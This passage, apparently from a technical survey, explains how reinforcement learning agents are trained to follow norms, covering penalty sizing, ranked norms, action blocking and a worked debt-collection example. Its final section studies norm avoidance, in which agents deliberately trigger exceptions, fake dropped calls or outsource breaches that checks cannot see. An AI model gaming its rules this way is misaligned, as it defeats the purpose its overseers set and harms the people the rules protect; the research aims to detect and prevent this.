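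Separate penalties avoid the contradiction. Suppose the penalty is 10 for staying at home, 1 for going unannounced and 1 for announcing a visit that never happens. If Jones goes and tells his neighbours, he incurs no penalty. If he stays at home, his total penalty is 10 if he keeps quiet and 11 if he announces a visit, so he keeps quiet. The learner only compares totals, so it never has to conclude that Jones both ought and ought not to tell them. For the same reason, the method does not answer the philosophical question of what Jones ought to do.

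The theorem-proving approach had the same weakness as the combined formula. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* acknowledges that its method may fail to capture contrary-to-duty obligations, and suggests making the penalty depend on how much of the norm system the agent has violated. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a version of the theorem-proving method that separately learns each action's expected task reward and expected number of violations. Fighting the bandits counts as two violations and unloading as one, so the agent can tell them apart, but the count gives a trivial breach the same weight as a serious one.

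An agent that rarely breaks its primary duty also gets little practice at the secondary duty, which applies after a breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) addresses this problem in testing. In its example, the agent should move to a checkpoint, and if it slips into a playground instead, it should return to the start and try again. The researchers forced the agent into the playground and then verified that the duty to return held there. A designer could similarly give the agent practice by starting some training episodes just after a breach.

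In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues tested three norms in Pac-Man. The first forbade eating ghosts, the second required the agent to eat one early in the game, and the third required it to stop for a turn after eating one. The agent ate about one ghost per game, so it had plenty of practice with the third norm. Agents trained without norms broke the third norm about 3.4 times per game. Among agents trained with penalties for violations, those using one learning algorithm never broke it in the test games, and those using another broke it about three times per thousand games.

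### Exceptions

The bolt represents a permission as an exception to a prohibition, with a credit that cancels the penalty. In the second merchant case, the norms forbade taking wood from trees but permitted it if the merchant had no wood yet:

- ◇( at tree ∧ extract ), with a penalty of 100;
- ◇( at tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has wood ), with a credit of 100.

For the first piece of wood, the norms' −100 and +100 cancel out, and the merchant keeps the task reward. The second piece brings a penalty of 100. After training, the merchant took wood exactly once.

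The two amounts must be equal. With a credit of 80, the permitted act would still reduce the merchant's reward by 20, so the merchant might not use its permission. With a credit of 120, the merchant would earn 20 on top of the task reward and would take the first piece of wood even if wood were worthless. The permission would then act as a compliance reward and encourage needless acts, as such rewards do. Both amounts must also be applied on the same step. If the credit came one step later, a discount factor of 0.9 would reduce it to 90.

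A designer could avoid the credit by writing the exception into the prohibition, as a penalty of 100 for extracting wood while already carrying some. But a designer can switch a separate credit on and off. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) had the agent learn separate values for each norm and let the permission begin only after 15 time steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the prohibition again. This would be useful for legal permissions that start or end on a known date.

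Equal amounts do not guarantee that an agent will use a permission. In the Pac-Man tests, one set of norms forbade eating ghosts but made an exception for blue ones. Agents trained with one algorithm ate 1.9 blue ghosts per game, about as many as agents without norms, but agents trained with another ate only 0.73. Neufeld and colleagues think the second algorithm had difficulty using the features it was given to tell the ghosts apart. If so, its agents were cautious because they couldn't distinguish lawful from unlawful acts, and changing the credit would be the wrong remedy.

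### Deadlines

The third merchant case required the agent, once it was at home, to reach the market before sunset. The violation formula is

◇( at home ∧ ( ¬at market U sundown ) )

with a penalty of 50. The merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

A deadline can also get an agent out of the inaction trap. In the 2025 paper, a merchant whose only norm was to avoid dangerous areas circled near its home until the episode ended, because nothing forced it to move. When it was also given a duty to reach the market by sunset, ranked above avoiding danger, it crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid, kept out of the other, and arrived on time. This is one small game, but the duty penalized inaction, as Li and Shi would want an outcome reward to do.

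Deadline penalties are harder to learn from than other penalties because they arrive long after the decisions that caused them. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. Agents without norms failed in 65% to 73% of games. Agents that received a list of features, such as the ghosts' positions, failed in 6% or 12% of games, depending on the algorithm. Agents that learned from images failed in 14% on average. When the researchers added the conflicting ban on eating ghosts, agents trained on images no longer played well. They attribute this to the delay between the choice not to eat a ghost and the penalty.

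Discounting adds to the problem. If the debt collector makes one decision an hour, a penalty of 50 that is five days away counts for about 15 with γ = 0.99 and for practically nothing with γ = 0.9. The discounted penalty grows as the deadline approaches, so a fully trained agent should still send the letter. But if the letter costs something to send, discounting favours waiting until the last hour, unless the agent has learned that waiting that long sometimes means missing the deadline.

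### The debt collector's notice and consent rules

The notice duty needs four labels:

- *first*: the collector conveys information about the debt to the consumer for the first time;
- *notice*: the collector provides the required information, in writing or during the first communication;
- *paid*: the consumer pays the debt;
- *five*: true at the midnight that ends the fifth day after the first communication.

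The violation formula is

◇( first ∧ ( ¬( notice ∨ paid ) U five ) )

Suppose the first conversation takes place on Monday, August 10, and the day after it counts as day one. If the agent gives all the information during the call, *first* and *notice* are true together and no duty remains. Otherwise the automaton moves to *pending*, and the agent can learn to send letters in that state. A payment on Wednesday or a letter on Thursday returns the automaton to the start. If neither has happened by the end of Saturday, August 15, the agent receives the penalty.

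The automaton then resets, and because *first* can be true only once for each debt, nothing would prompt the agent to send the late notice. The designer can add a contrary-to-duty obligation to send it within two more days. Regulation F sets no second deadline, so the designer chooses the length. If the penalty for each breach is 20, the total penalty is 0 for a notice sent on time, 20 for one sent a day late, and 40 for one never sent.

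Each debt needs its own copy of the automaton, because one consumer's notice may still be pending when the collector first speaks to another consumer. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* describes a similar difficulty with rent, which an earlier formalisation could not handle because the duty to pay it recurs.

For the calling hours, take the earlier figures: a late call is worth 12, waiting is worth 10, and the penalty is 3. The prohibition and its exceptions are

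- ◇( late ∧ call ), with a penalty of 3;
- ◇( late ∧ call ∧ ( consent ∨ court ) ), with a credit of 3.

Here *consent* means that the consumer has validly agreed to late calls, and *court* means that a court has permitted them. If either holds, a late call is worth 12 and the agent calls; otherwise it is worth 9 and the agent waits.

Small mistakes in the second formula would give the agent new incentives to call. If the designer left out *late*, the agent would earn 3 for every afternoon call to a consumer who had consented to late calls. If the designer wrote separate credits for consent and for court permission, the agent would earn −3 + 3 + 3 = 3 for every late call to a consumer covered by both.

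A credit that is too large can even make the agent prefer the night. Say a consumer who has consented is easier to reach in the afternoon, so that an afternoon call is worth 13. With a credit of 3, the agent calls in the afternoon. With a credit of 5, the late call is worth 14, so the agent rings at ten at night. (Even a correct credit leaves the agent free to seek out consent on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

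This rule is stable, so it seems safer to leave out the credit and penalise ◇( late ∧ call ∧ ¬consent ∧ ¬court ). The designer would have to rewrite the formula if the exceptions changed, but an error in it could not reward the agent for calling.

### Obligations as probabilities

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) treats the norm as a constraint separate from the reward. It expresses an obligation as a minimum probability. For example, the agent must have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. The task reward is then used to rank only the policies that meet this requirement.

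Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the obligation. It goes through the states one by one, works out which actions keep the probability above the threshold, and switches to the one with the highest task value if that is an improvement. It stops when no single change helps, so the final policy meets the obligation but may not be the best one that does. In their tests, on one problem with four states and another with six, the algorithm sometimes stopped at an inferior policy. Random exploration helped, but for the goal-and-hazard obligation the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting.

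This approach has no penalty that a large enough gain could outweigh. For the debt collector, a designer would choose a tolerable failure rate for notices, such as one in a hundred. That rate is easier to explain to a regulator than a penalty of 20. However, unlike the restraining bolt, the algorithm needs to know the probability of every transition, and nobody knows the exact probability that a given consumer will answer the phone.

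It also does not provide contrary-to-duty obligations. When the agent can no longer fulfil its obligation, the algorithm allows every action, so a collector that had permanently missed its deadline would be unconstrained unless the designer added a separate obligation for that situation. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms to future work.

### Obligations learned from demonstrations

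Writing formulas takes expertise, so it would help if an agent could learn its duties by watching others. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), propose a very cautious way to do this. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each of those as permitted. It treats any action that no demonstrator took in that state as forbidden. It then uses reinforcement learning only to choose among permitted actions.

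They tested the method in a simulated supermarket with norms including bans on shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit. For the task of fetching a basket, 1,000 demonstrations gave the learner an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 locations where it had to make a decision. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. It also broke no norms while learning. On the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

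The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the demonstrators were also reinforcement learners. For the basket task, the researchers trained them with a penalty of 50 per violation and used hand-written programs to detect violations. People could give the demonstrations instead, but someone would have to make sure they followed the rules.

The learner also can't distinguish a duty from a habit, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge. If every recorded collector sent the notice on day two, the agent would infer that it must do the same, even though the law allows five days. It can infer more general duties by comparing different demonstrations, such as getting a basket and later paying for the goods, but these specify an order of events without a deadline.

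Unfamiliar situations are a bigger problem. The method assumes that every action has its intended result. If chance puts the agent in a state that no demonstrator visited, the method classifies that state as forbidden and provides no information about how to leave it. Demonstrators who never break a rule also never show what to do after breaking one. A collector trained only on flawless files would therefore have no example of a late notice. Its designers would need to include files in which somebody missed the deadline and then corrected the mistake. They would also need to label the missed deadline as a breach, so that the agent doesn't learn that missing it is a permitted alternative to meeting it.

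## How large a penalty must be, and which norm comes first

So far, the debt collector's penalties have been round numbers, such as 3 for a late call and 20 for a missed notice. Whether a penalty is large enough depends on how much the agent gains by breaking the rule, which varies by consumer.

### A penalty is a price

As with the imperfect legality checks discussed earlier, the deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the penalty for a late call is 10 and the check catches half of all late calls, so the expected penalty is 5. The agent then calls late whenever it gains more than 5 by doing so. If a late call gains 2, the agent waits until morning, but if the consumer owes more and the call gains 8, the agent makes it.

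If 8 is the largest possible gain, the penalty must exceed 16 to deter every late call. A designer rarely knows the largest gain in advance, and can't just pick an enormous penalty, because of the false alarms and needless inaction described earlier.

### Do people treat penalties as prices?

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. A parking fee is a price and a fine for blocking a fire station is a sanction, even if both are $50. According to a summary by the economics website Living Economics, some people treat sanctions as prices and discount them by the chance of getting caught. But most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so the exact penalty may matter less than choosing the right standard. One reason is that a person's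 costs jump as soon as they cross into forbidden conduct.

The jump affects a learning agent too, even though it has no conscience. Suppose the sixth call of the week is worth 2 to the collector, the seventh 1.5 and the eighth 1. If every call after the seventh brings a penalty, the agent stops at seven whether the penalty is 2 or 200. If the designer instead charges for every call, a charge of 1.2 also stops the agent at seven, but 0.8 allows an eighth call and 1.7 prevents the seventh. Errors in the size of a sanction therefore matter less than errors in the size of a charge, as long as the sanction exceeds the gain from the extra call. If an eighth call were worth 50, the agent would still make it at a penalty of 2, whereas many people would not.

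Small penalties can also backfire with people. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

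A reinforcement learner with no such feelings to lose should not react this way. Let R and N be the expected task reward and number of violations under the best policy at penalty P, and R′ and N′ the same quantities at a higher penalty P′. Each policy is best at its own penalty, so

R − PN ≥ R′ − PN′ and R′ − P′N′ ≥ R − P′N

Adding the two inequalities gives (P′ − P)(N − N′) ≥ 0, so N′ can't be larger than N. If training finds the best policy, raising the penalty never increases violations of that norm, though it can increase violations of other norms.

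### Separate values for reward and violations

Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, seems to make the size of the penalty irrelevant. For each action, the agent learns one estimate of future task reward and another of future penalties. Every action that a theorem prover finds illegal incurs the same fixed penalty p. Neufeld proves that a policy that minimises expected penalties for one value of p also minimises them for every other value.

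The proof is that raising the penalty from 1 to 50 multiplies every policy's expected total penalty by 50, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. But this order depends only on violations, so the agent must still combine it with the task reward. Neufeld tested two ways of doing so.

One way is to rank avoiding penalties strictly above task value. In each state, the agent keeps only the actions with the smallest expected penalty, then picks the one with the highest task value. The size of the penalty then doesn't affect the choice. If a late call is worth 12 and waiting is worth 10, the agent waits whether the penalty for calling late is 0.01 or 1,000.

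The other way is to multiply the penalties by a weight w and then add the two values. The agent then waits only if w × p exceeds 2. A weight of 3 with a penalty of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 with a penalty of 3, so the designer must find the right weight instead of the right penalty. An earlier proof guarantees that a suitable weight exists if some policy minimises violations from every state.

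The strict version is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by the first priority and uses the second only to break ties, the way a dictionary sorts words letter by letter. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that such an ordering ranks an infinitesimal gain on the first priority above a large gain on the second.

In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, both versions learned the same policy in 9,000 training games. They ate the ghost in about one test game in seven, compared with six in seven for an agent trained without the norm. Better agents exist for this maze, so training had not found the policy that the theorem describes. In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schiehl (2023) trained agents in the same maze for 19,000 games with a nearly strict ranking. Agents that stored their values in a table ate about 37 ghosts per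 1,000 games, and agents that used a neural network ate about one. The best network won all 1,000 test games without eating a ghost and averaged 597 points, two below the maximum.

An agent that minimises its total violations may break a norm on purpose. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, changed the merchant's map so that avoiding one dangerous area would later force it through two others. The merchant chose to enter the first area, because one violation is fewer than two. A debt-collection agent trained this way might make an illegal call tonight to avoid making two tomorrow, which few courts would excuse.

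### Computing penalties from a ranking

Most agents face several norms, and the designer may know which matters more without knowing what each penalty should be. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced the ordered normative restraining bolt, which computes the penalties from a ranking of the norms. Each norm gets its own value function, which records −1 for every violation, and the task comes last. The computation has three steps:

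1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that would be best under some choice of penalties.
2. From these, the program picks the policy with the fewest violations of the top norm. It breaks ties by violations of the second norm, and so on down to the task reward.
3. A linear program, a standard tool for optimising a sum under constraints, finds the smallest penalties at which this policy beats all the others.

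The agent then trains with these penalties in the usual way.

A made-up example with one norm shows what the first step does. Suppose the debt collector has three policies for a consumer who works long shifts:

| Policy | Violations | Task value | Total at penalty P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late calls | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One late call | 1 | 14 | 14 − P |
| Two late calls | 2 | 30 | 30 − 2P |

The agent makes two late calls if the penalty is below 10 and none if it is above 10, so the program would return a penalty just over 10. Making one late call is not the best policy at any penalty, so the first step leaves that policy out. A designer willing to tolerate exactly one late call could not teach the agent that policy by adjusting the penalty.

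In the merchant game, the researchers ranked the duty to reach the market before sunset above the ban on dangerous areas. The program computed a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm probably needed the smaller penalty because the merchant already earns a lot by selling goods at the market. The size of a penalty therefore does not reliably show how important a norm is. For the merchant that had to give up its goods when attacked, the computed penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for fighting. These are roughly half the penalties of 5 and 120 the researchers had earlier chosen by hand.

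Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if no other policy does better on any norm from any state. Their first theorem is that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of every norm, which follows almost directly from the definition because each violation counts as −1. But since later violations are discounted, the agent may postpone a violation even if it will then commit two. With γ = 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count for only 0.70 in total, less than one violation now.

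A maximally compliant policy exists only if the norms don't conflict. The researchers require that, in every state, at least one action is best for every norm at once. Suppose a court forbids the debt collector all contact with a consumer who is still owed the required notice. Sending the notice would break the order, but not sending it would miss the deadline, so no policy minimises both kinds of violation. In such cases, the designer's ranking decides which norm comes first. If the court order ranks first, the program looks for the policies with the fewest breaches of the order and uses the notice requirement only to choose among those that tie. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a best policy under the ranking always exists, and that the penalties they compute produce it.

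The computation takes a lot of time and memory. The first step can have to keep as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is about a trillion for 4 actions and 20 states. The number is usually far smaller in practice, but finding two penalties for the merchant game still took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

### Limits on expected violations

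A designer can also limit the average number of violations instead of choosing a penalty. In a constrained Markov decision process, violations have a cost C that is separate from the reward, and the agent must solve this problem:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ C ] ≤ limit

A common training method subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty automatically. The designer sets a limit on the average number of violations. Training raises the penalty when the agent's average is above that limit and lowers it when the average is below.

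This can produce policies that a fixed penalty cannot. In the shift worker example, with no discounting and a limit of one late call per consumer on average, the best policy makes two late calls to half of the consumers and none to the rest. It is worth (10 + 30)/2 = 20 per consumer, whereas one late call to everyone is worth 14. If some consumers owe more than others, the agent will make its late calls to those who owe more.

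A limit on the average therefore allows a quota of violations, which the law on calling hours does not. Such a limit makes more sense for failures that nobody can rule out, such as letters lost in the post. Setting the limit to zero removes the quota, but no policy can meet that limit if every policy carries some risk of a violation.

Strict ranking is an alternative to a fixed limit. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed ranked learning algorithms that provably converge to the right policy, and compared them with constrained methods on safety problems. Not every ranked method has such a proof. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier approaches, some of which never reached the goal, as heuristics without guarantees, because the usual equation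 linking the value of one state to that of the next does not apply.

### Blocking illegal actions

A designer can avoid relying on penalties by removing illegal actions from the agent's options. The normative supervisor does this at each step. A phone agent could have a much simpler block that disables calling between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m., so that it can't make a late call however large the debt.

The agent may perform badly, though, if it made its plans without the block. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* reports these results for the small Pac-Man maze:

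| Training | Blocking in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The block stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts but made it play much worse. The norm-guided agent had already learned to play without eating ghosts, so the block only had to correct its remaining mistakes. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the norm-guided agent ate 34 ghosts per 1,000 games without the block and 21 with it, while the ordinary agent with the block ate 43. The ordinary agent probably did worse because it got trapped between two scared ghosts, as in the earlier tests of the supervisor.

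Neufeld illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that has planned a route along a private road. A supervisor that detects this only at the entrance makes the car turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or illegally drive back the way it came. Blocking the car at the entrance therefore helps cause a violation that better planning would have avoided.

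Blocking is also awkward for duties to act. To enforce the debt collector's duty to send a notice, the block would have to remove every other action shortly before the deadline. If it does so only in the last hour and the mail system is down, the notice will be late.

Running a theorem prover at every step is slow, but Neufeld found that a program can work out the verdicts in advance. In the merchant game, this took about half a second and cut training time by more than 99%. But the method checks each combination of relevant facts, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations.

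### When strict ranking fails

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues object to strict ranking, which they had used the year before. Under such a ranking, a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions should never leave the garage, where collisions are impossible. Every trip carries some risk, and no benefit from the trip can make up for it. A strict ranking can therefore cause the same inaction trap as a large penalty.

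Strict ranking also fails when the agent cannot avoid the risk by staying at home. Suppose a car already on the road has two routes. The first has a collision risk of 1.000 in a million, but the car must speed and will miss its destination. The second has a risk of 1.001 in a million, and the car can keep to the speed limit and arrive on time. An agent that strictly ranks avoiding collisions first takes the first route. Two risks are almost never exactly equal, so lower-ranked norms and the task hardly ever affect the choice.

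Like the car in the garage, the strictly ranked agent in the 2022 Pac-Man experiments stayed in its starting position in the larger maze, where it could not eat a ghost. Schiehl's agents also did worse in a more complex maze than in a small one. Strict ranking seems to work when the agent can do its job with practically no risk of breaking the top norm, as in the small maze, but few jobs outside games are like that. If the debt collector's top norm is never to harass anyone, the agent shouldn't phone at all, because any conversation might upset somebody.

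One remedy is to ignore small differences in expected violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives an example with three actions. The first has no expected violations and a reward of 10, the second has one and a reward of 20, and the third has 0.2 and a reward of 15. A strict agent picks the first. An agent with a tolerance of 0.3 treats the first and third as equally lawful and picks the third because its reward is higher. In a simulated taxi task, an agent with a tolerance of one violation took a short cut across a pavement, which the strict agent avoided.

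A tolerance also prevents tiny errors in learned values from deciding between two equally lawful actions. But it applies at every decision, so small risks can add up. In the worst case, the agent's discounted violations rise by the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.3 and γ = 0.99, that is 30 extra discounted violations.

### A looser ranking

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler suggest that the designer instead define a score for the agent's overall conduct, then search for penalties that produce a high score. Their score is

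average reward / highest possible reward + Σ bʳ × (1 − violations / most possible violations), summed over all norms

where r is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b is a number of at least 1. Two norms may share a rank. If b is large enough, the score reproduces a strict ranking. If b is close to 1, the norms and the task count about equally. The researchers used b = 10.

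In one Pac-Man test, the agent had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100 (rank 2) and was not allowed to eat orange ghosts (rank 1). Avoiding every violation of the first norm adds 100 to the score, and avoiding every violation of the second adds 10. In each game, the agent can miss the deadline once and eat at most two orange ghosts, so one extra missed deadline in 100 games lowers the score as much as 20 extra orange ghosts.

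So the looser ranking requires the designer to choose numbers again, but more useful ones. The designer decides how many violations of one norm are as bad as one violation of another, instead of guessing how many points will deter an agent from eating a ghost. For the debt collector, that might mean deciding how many late notices are as bad as one threat. The question is still difficult, but lawyers can discuss it without knowing anything about the agent's rewards.

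A search program picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm, trains five agents with those penalties, and scores each agent over 1,000 games. It uses the scores only to choose the next penalties, not to train the agents, and stops after 100 trials. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length would take about 2,500 core-hours. That is a lot of computation for one or two norms, but unlike convex hull value iteration, the search is feasible for agents that use neural networks. In the merchant game, it found different penalties from the 2025 method but led to the same policy.

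### Results with deep learning

In these experiments, Pac-Man could eat up to four ghosts per game. The researchers used two standard learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action with a neural network, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The table shows averages over 20 trained agents, each tested in 10,000 games:

| Norms | Algorithm | Missed the deadline to eat a ghost | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
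|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | (3.71 ghosts eaten) | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 72.7% | (3.64 ghosts eaten) | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat one early, but eating any is forbidden | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Eat one early, but eating any is forbidden | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Eat one early, but no orange ones | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
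| Eat one early, but no orange ones | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |

When the only norm was the ban on eating ghosts, violations almost disappeared and the agents won more games than before. Their scores fell because they gave up the points for ghosts. The search chose a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points that a ghost is worth. A penalty a little over 200 should be enough to make eating a ghost unprofitable. A larger one also gives the agent a reason to avoid places where it might eat a ghost by accident, which probably explains part of the difference. Agents that learned from images of the game committed even fewer violations, about one per thousand games.

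Neufeld and colleagues compare these results with published ones for two methods that use a planner to correct the agent's behaviour. Those agents broke the ban 0.06 and 0.19 times per game. The restraining bolt did better and needs no model of the game, but its agents had more training.

The third pair of norms conflicts directly, since the agent must eat one ghost and may not eat any. The duty to eat one ranks higher, so the ideal agent eats exactly one. PPO came close to this, but DQN did badly, and its low violation counts are misleading. DQN missed the deadline for eating a ghost in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the other half, the game must have ended before DQN ate a ghost or reached the 100-point deadline, so it broke neither norm only because it had barely played.

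The norms in the last pair are logically compatible, because the agent can eat a blue ghost early and leave the orange ones alone. But if an orange ghost is closer, waiting for a blue one risks missing the deadline. The researchers varied b and checked which of their tested penalties scored best at each value. Raising b towards a strict ranking made the agent miss only slightly fewer deadlines but eat many more orange ghosts. This supports their objection to strict ranking, though only for one pair of norms in one game.

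The search also does not reliably find the best penalties. With an alternative set of penalties for the same two norms, DQN agents missed 7.8% of deadlines instead of 17.3% and ate 0.05 orange ghosts per game instead of 0.21, though they scored about 40 fewer points per game. By the search's own scoring, these penalties should have ranked above the ones it selected. Five agents per trial may be too few to tell good penalties from lucky training runs.

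## Keeping to the wording of a law while defeating its purpose

A violation penalty affects only conduct that the legality check counts as a violation, and an agent can often get what a norm was meant to deny it without committing a violation. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this norm avoidance. The agent formally keeps to a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. People do this too. Dog adoptions rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owning a dog let people get around the restrictions on going outside.

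### Walking up to the orange ghost

Benoît Alcaraz develops the idea in a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, and illustrates it with Pac-Man. The norm forbids eating ghosts, but an exception, meant as a last resort for self-protection, lets Pac-Man eat an orange ghost that is right next to it. Since ghosts are worth points, Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ghosts so that it is allowed to eat them.

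A larger penalty does not help. Suppose a ghost is worth 200 points, the detour to reach it loses the agent 10, and the exception cancels the penalty P. The agent then earns 200 − 10 − P + P = 190, whatever P is.

The tests of the normative supervisor described earlier included something close to this example, which Alcaraz did not run. In one version, the ban on eating ghosts lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man broke it. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Under the ordinary ban, it ate 43, each a violation. The researchers thought Pac-Man had learned from the extra points to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is plausible, but a rise from 43 violations to 55 could easily be due to chance.

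### A formal definition

In the thesis, a norm is *defeated* when an exception to it applies. The agent *fails to comply* when it does what the norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies. It *violates* the norm only if it fails to comply and no exception applies. When Pac-Man eats the orange ghost beside it, it fails to comply, but an exception applies, so it receives no penalty for a violation.

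Failing to comply with a defeated norm counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has one of these excuses:

- Something outside the agent triggered the exception, and the agent has no way to reach its goal that complies with the norm.
- The agent triggered the exception while lawfully pursuing a goal, and it had no lawful way to reach that goal without triggering it.

(Read literally, the thesis's wording demands both excuses at once, but its own test cases accept either.)

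To apply this, the training system must decide who triggered the exception. The agent learns an estimate Q_D(s, a, n) of whether norm n will be defeated after action a, where 0 means it will not be and −1 means it will. The agent is responsible if some other action x would have made the exception less likely:

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

If no available action would have made the exception less likely, the agent is not responsible.

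This test is strict because it ignores both the size of the difference and the reason for the action. Suppose a consumer is 5% likely to volunteer consent to late calls if the debt collector phones in the afternoon, and 2% likely if it sends a letter. A collector that phones is then responsible for any consent it receives, even if it never raised the subject. Small errors in the learned estimates could also make an agent responsible for an exception it did nothing to bring about.

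### Ranking self-made exceptions

The proposed remedy is a lexicographic ordering over separately learned value estimates. Alcaraz tried three versions:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then failures to comply under exceptions that the agent itself triggered, and only then maximises the task reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two priorities just above the task reward. The agent should reach as many of its goals as possible, and among the ways of doing so it should prefer the one that complies most fully.
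- **Lex-O** uses the same ranking as Lex-C but forgives a self-made exception if the agent triggered it on a lawful path to another goal.

Alcaraz compared them with an agent that simply maximises task reward, in six tiny environments without any randomness:

| Situation | Correct conduct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no other route. | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
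| The same, but a longer route exists. | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than its optimal amount from a shared energy pool. | Draw the optimal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the agent draws less in order to share with its neighbours. | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late, and it earns more by waiting for extra passengers. | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
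| The same, but serving a busy stop is also one of the tram's goals. | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex-O was right in all six cases. But Alcaraz built the cases from the same distinctions that the definition uses, so the result mainly confirms that the algorithm implements the definition. Someone who thinks the energy-sharing agent should not buy from the grid would instead give Lex-C the perfect score.

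The comparison agent is also a weak one because it has no penalties. In the third situation, it breaks the rule instead of using the exception. An agent trained with violation penalties would be a better comparison, because it would presumably deliberately draw less energy, which is the behaviour the remedy is supposed to prevent.

Randomness would make the problem much harder. Alcaraz suggests tolerating small differences between actions in such environments but does not test this. Neufeld and colleagues' objection to strict rankings also applies here, since almost every action slightly changes the chance of an exception. Lex-C and Lex-O also require the designer to label every goal, and none of the versions covers two agents that trigger exceptions for each other.

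### Three kinds of conduct with the same score

Norm avoidance is hard to penalise partly because it looks, to a reward signal, like conduct that deserves quite different treatment. Suppose the debt collector has used up its calls for the week. It might do any of the following:

- It sends a letter, which the limit on calls does not cover. This is ordinary lawful planning.
- It hangs up in the middle of settlement talks and calls straight back, because a dropped line may excuse the extra call. This exploits an exception.
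- It pays an outside service to make an eighth call, which never appears in its own call log. This is a breach that the check cannot see.

In each case the agent may collect money and receives no penalty. The designer presumably wants to allow the letter, discourage the deliberate hang-up and punish the outsourced call.

One way courts separate such cases is purposive interpretation, reading a rule in light of the harm it was meant to prevent. An allowance for dropped lines exists so that people can finish interrupted conversations, and a court could well decide that it doesn't cover a caller who hangs up deliberately. To imitate this, the legality check needs a statement of each rule's purpose and some way to tell whether the conduct served it. An automaton that receives only the label *line dropped* can't tell, but a learned judge that reads the transcript might be able to. Even then, the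 agent could learn to fake a bad connection.

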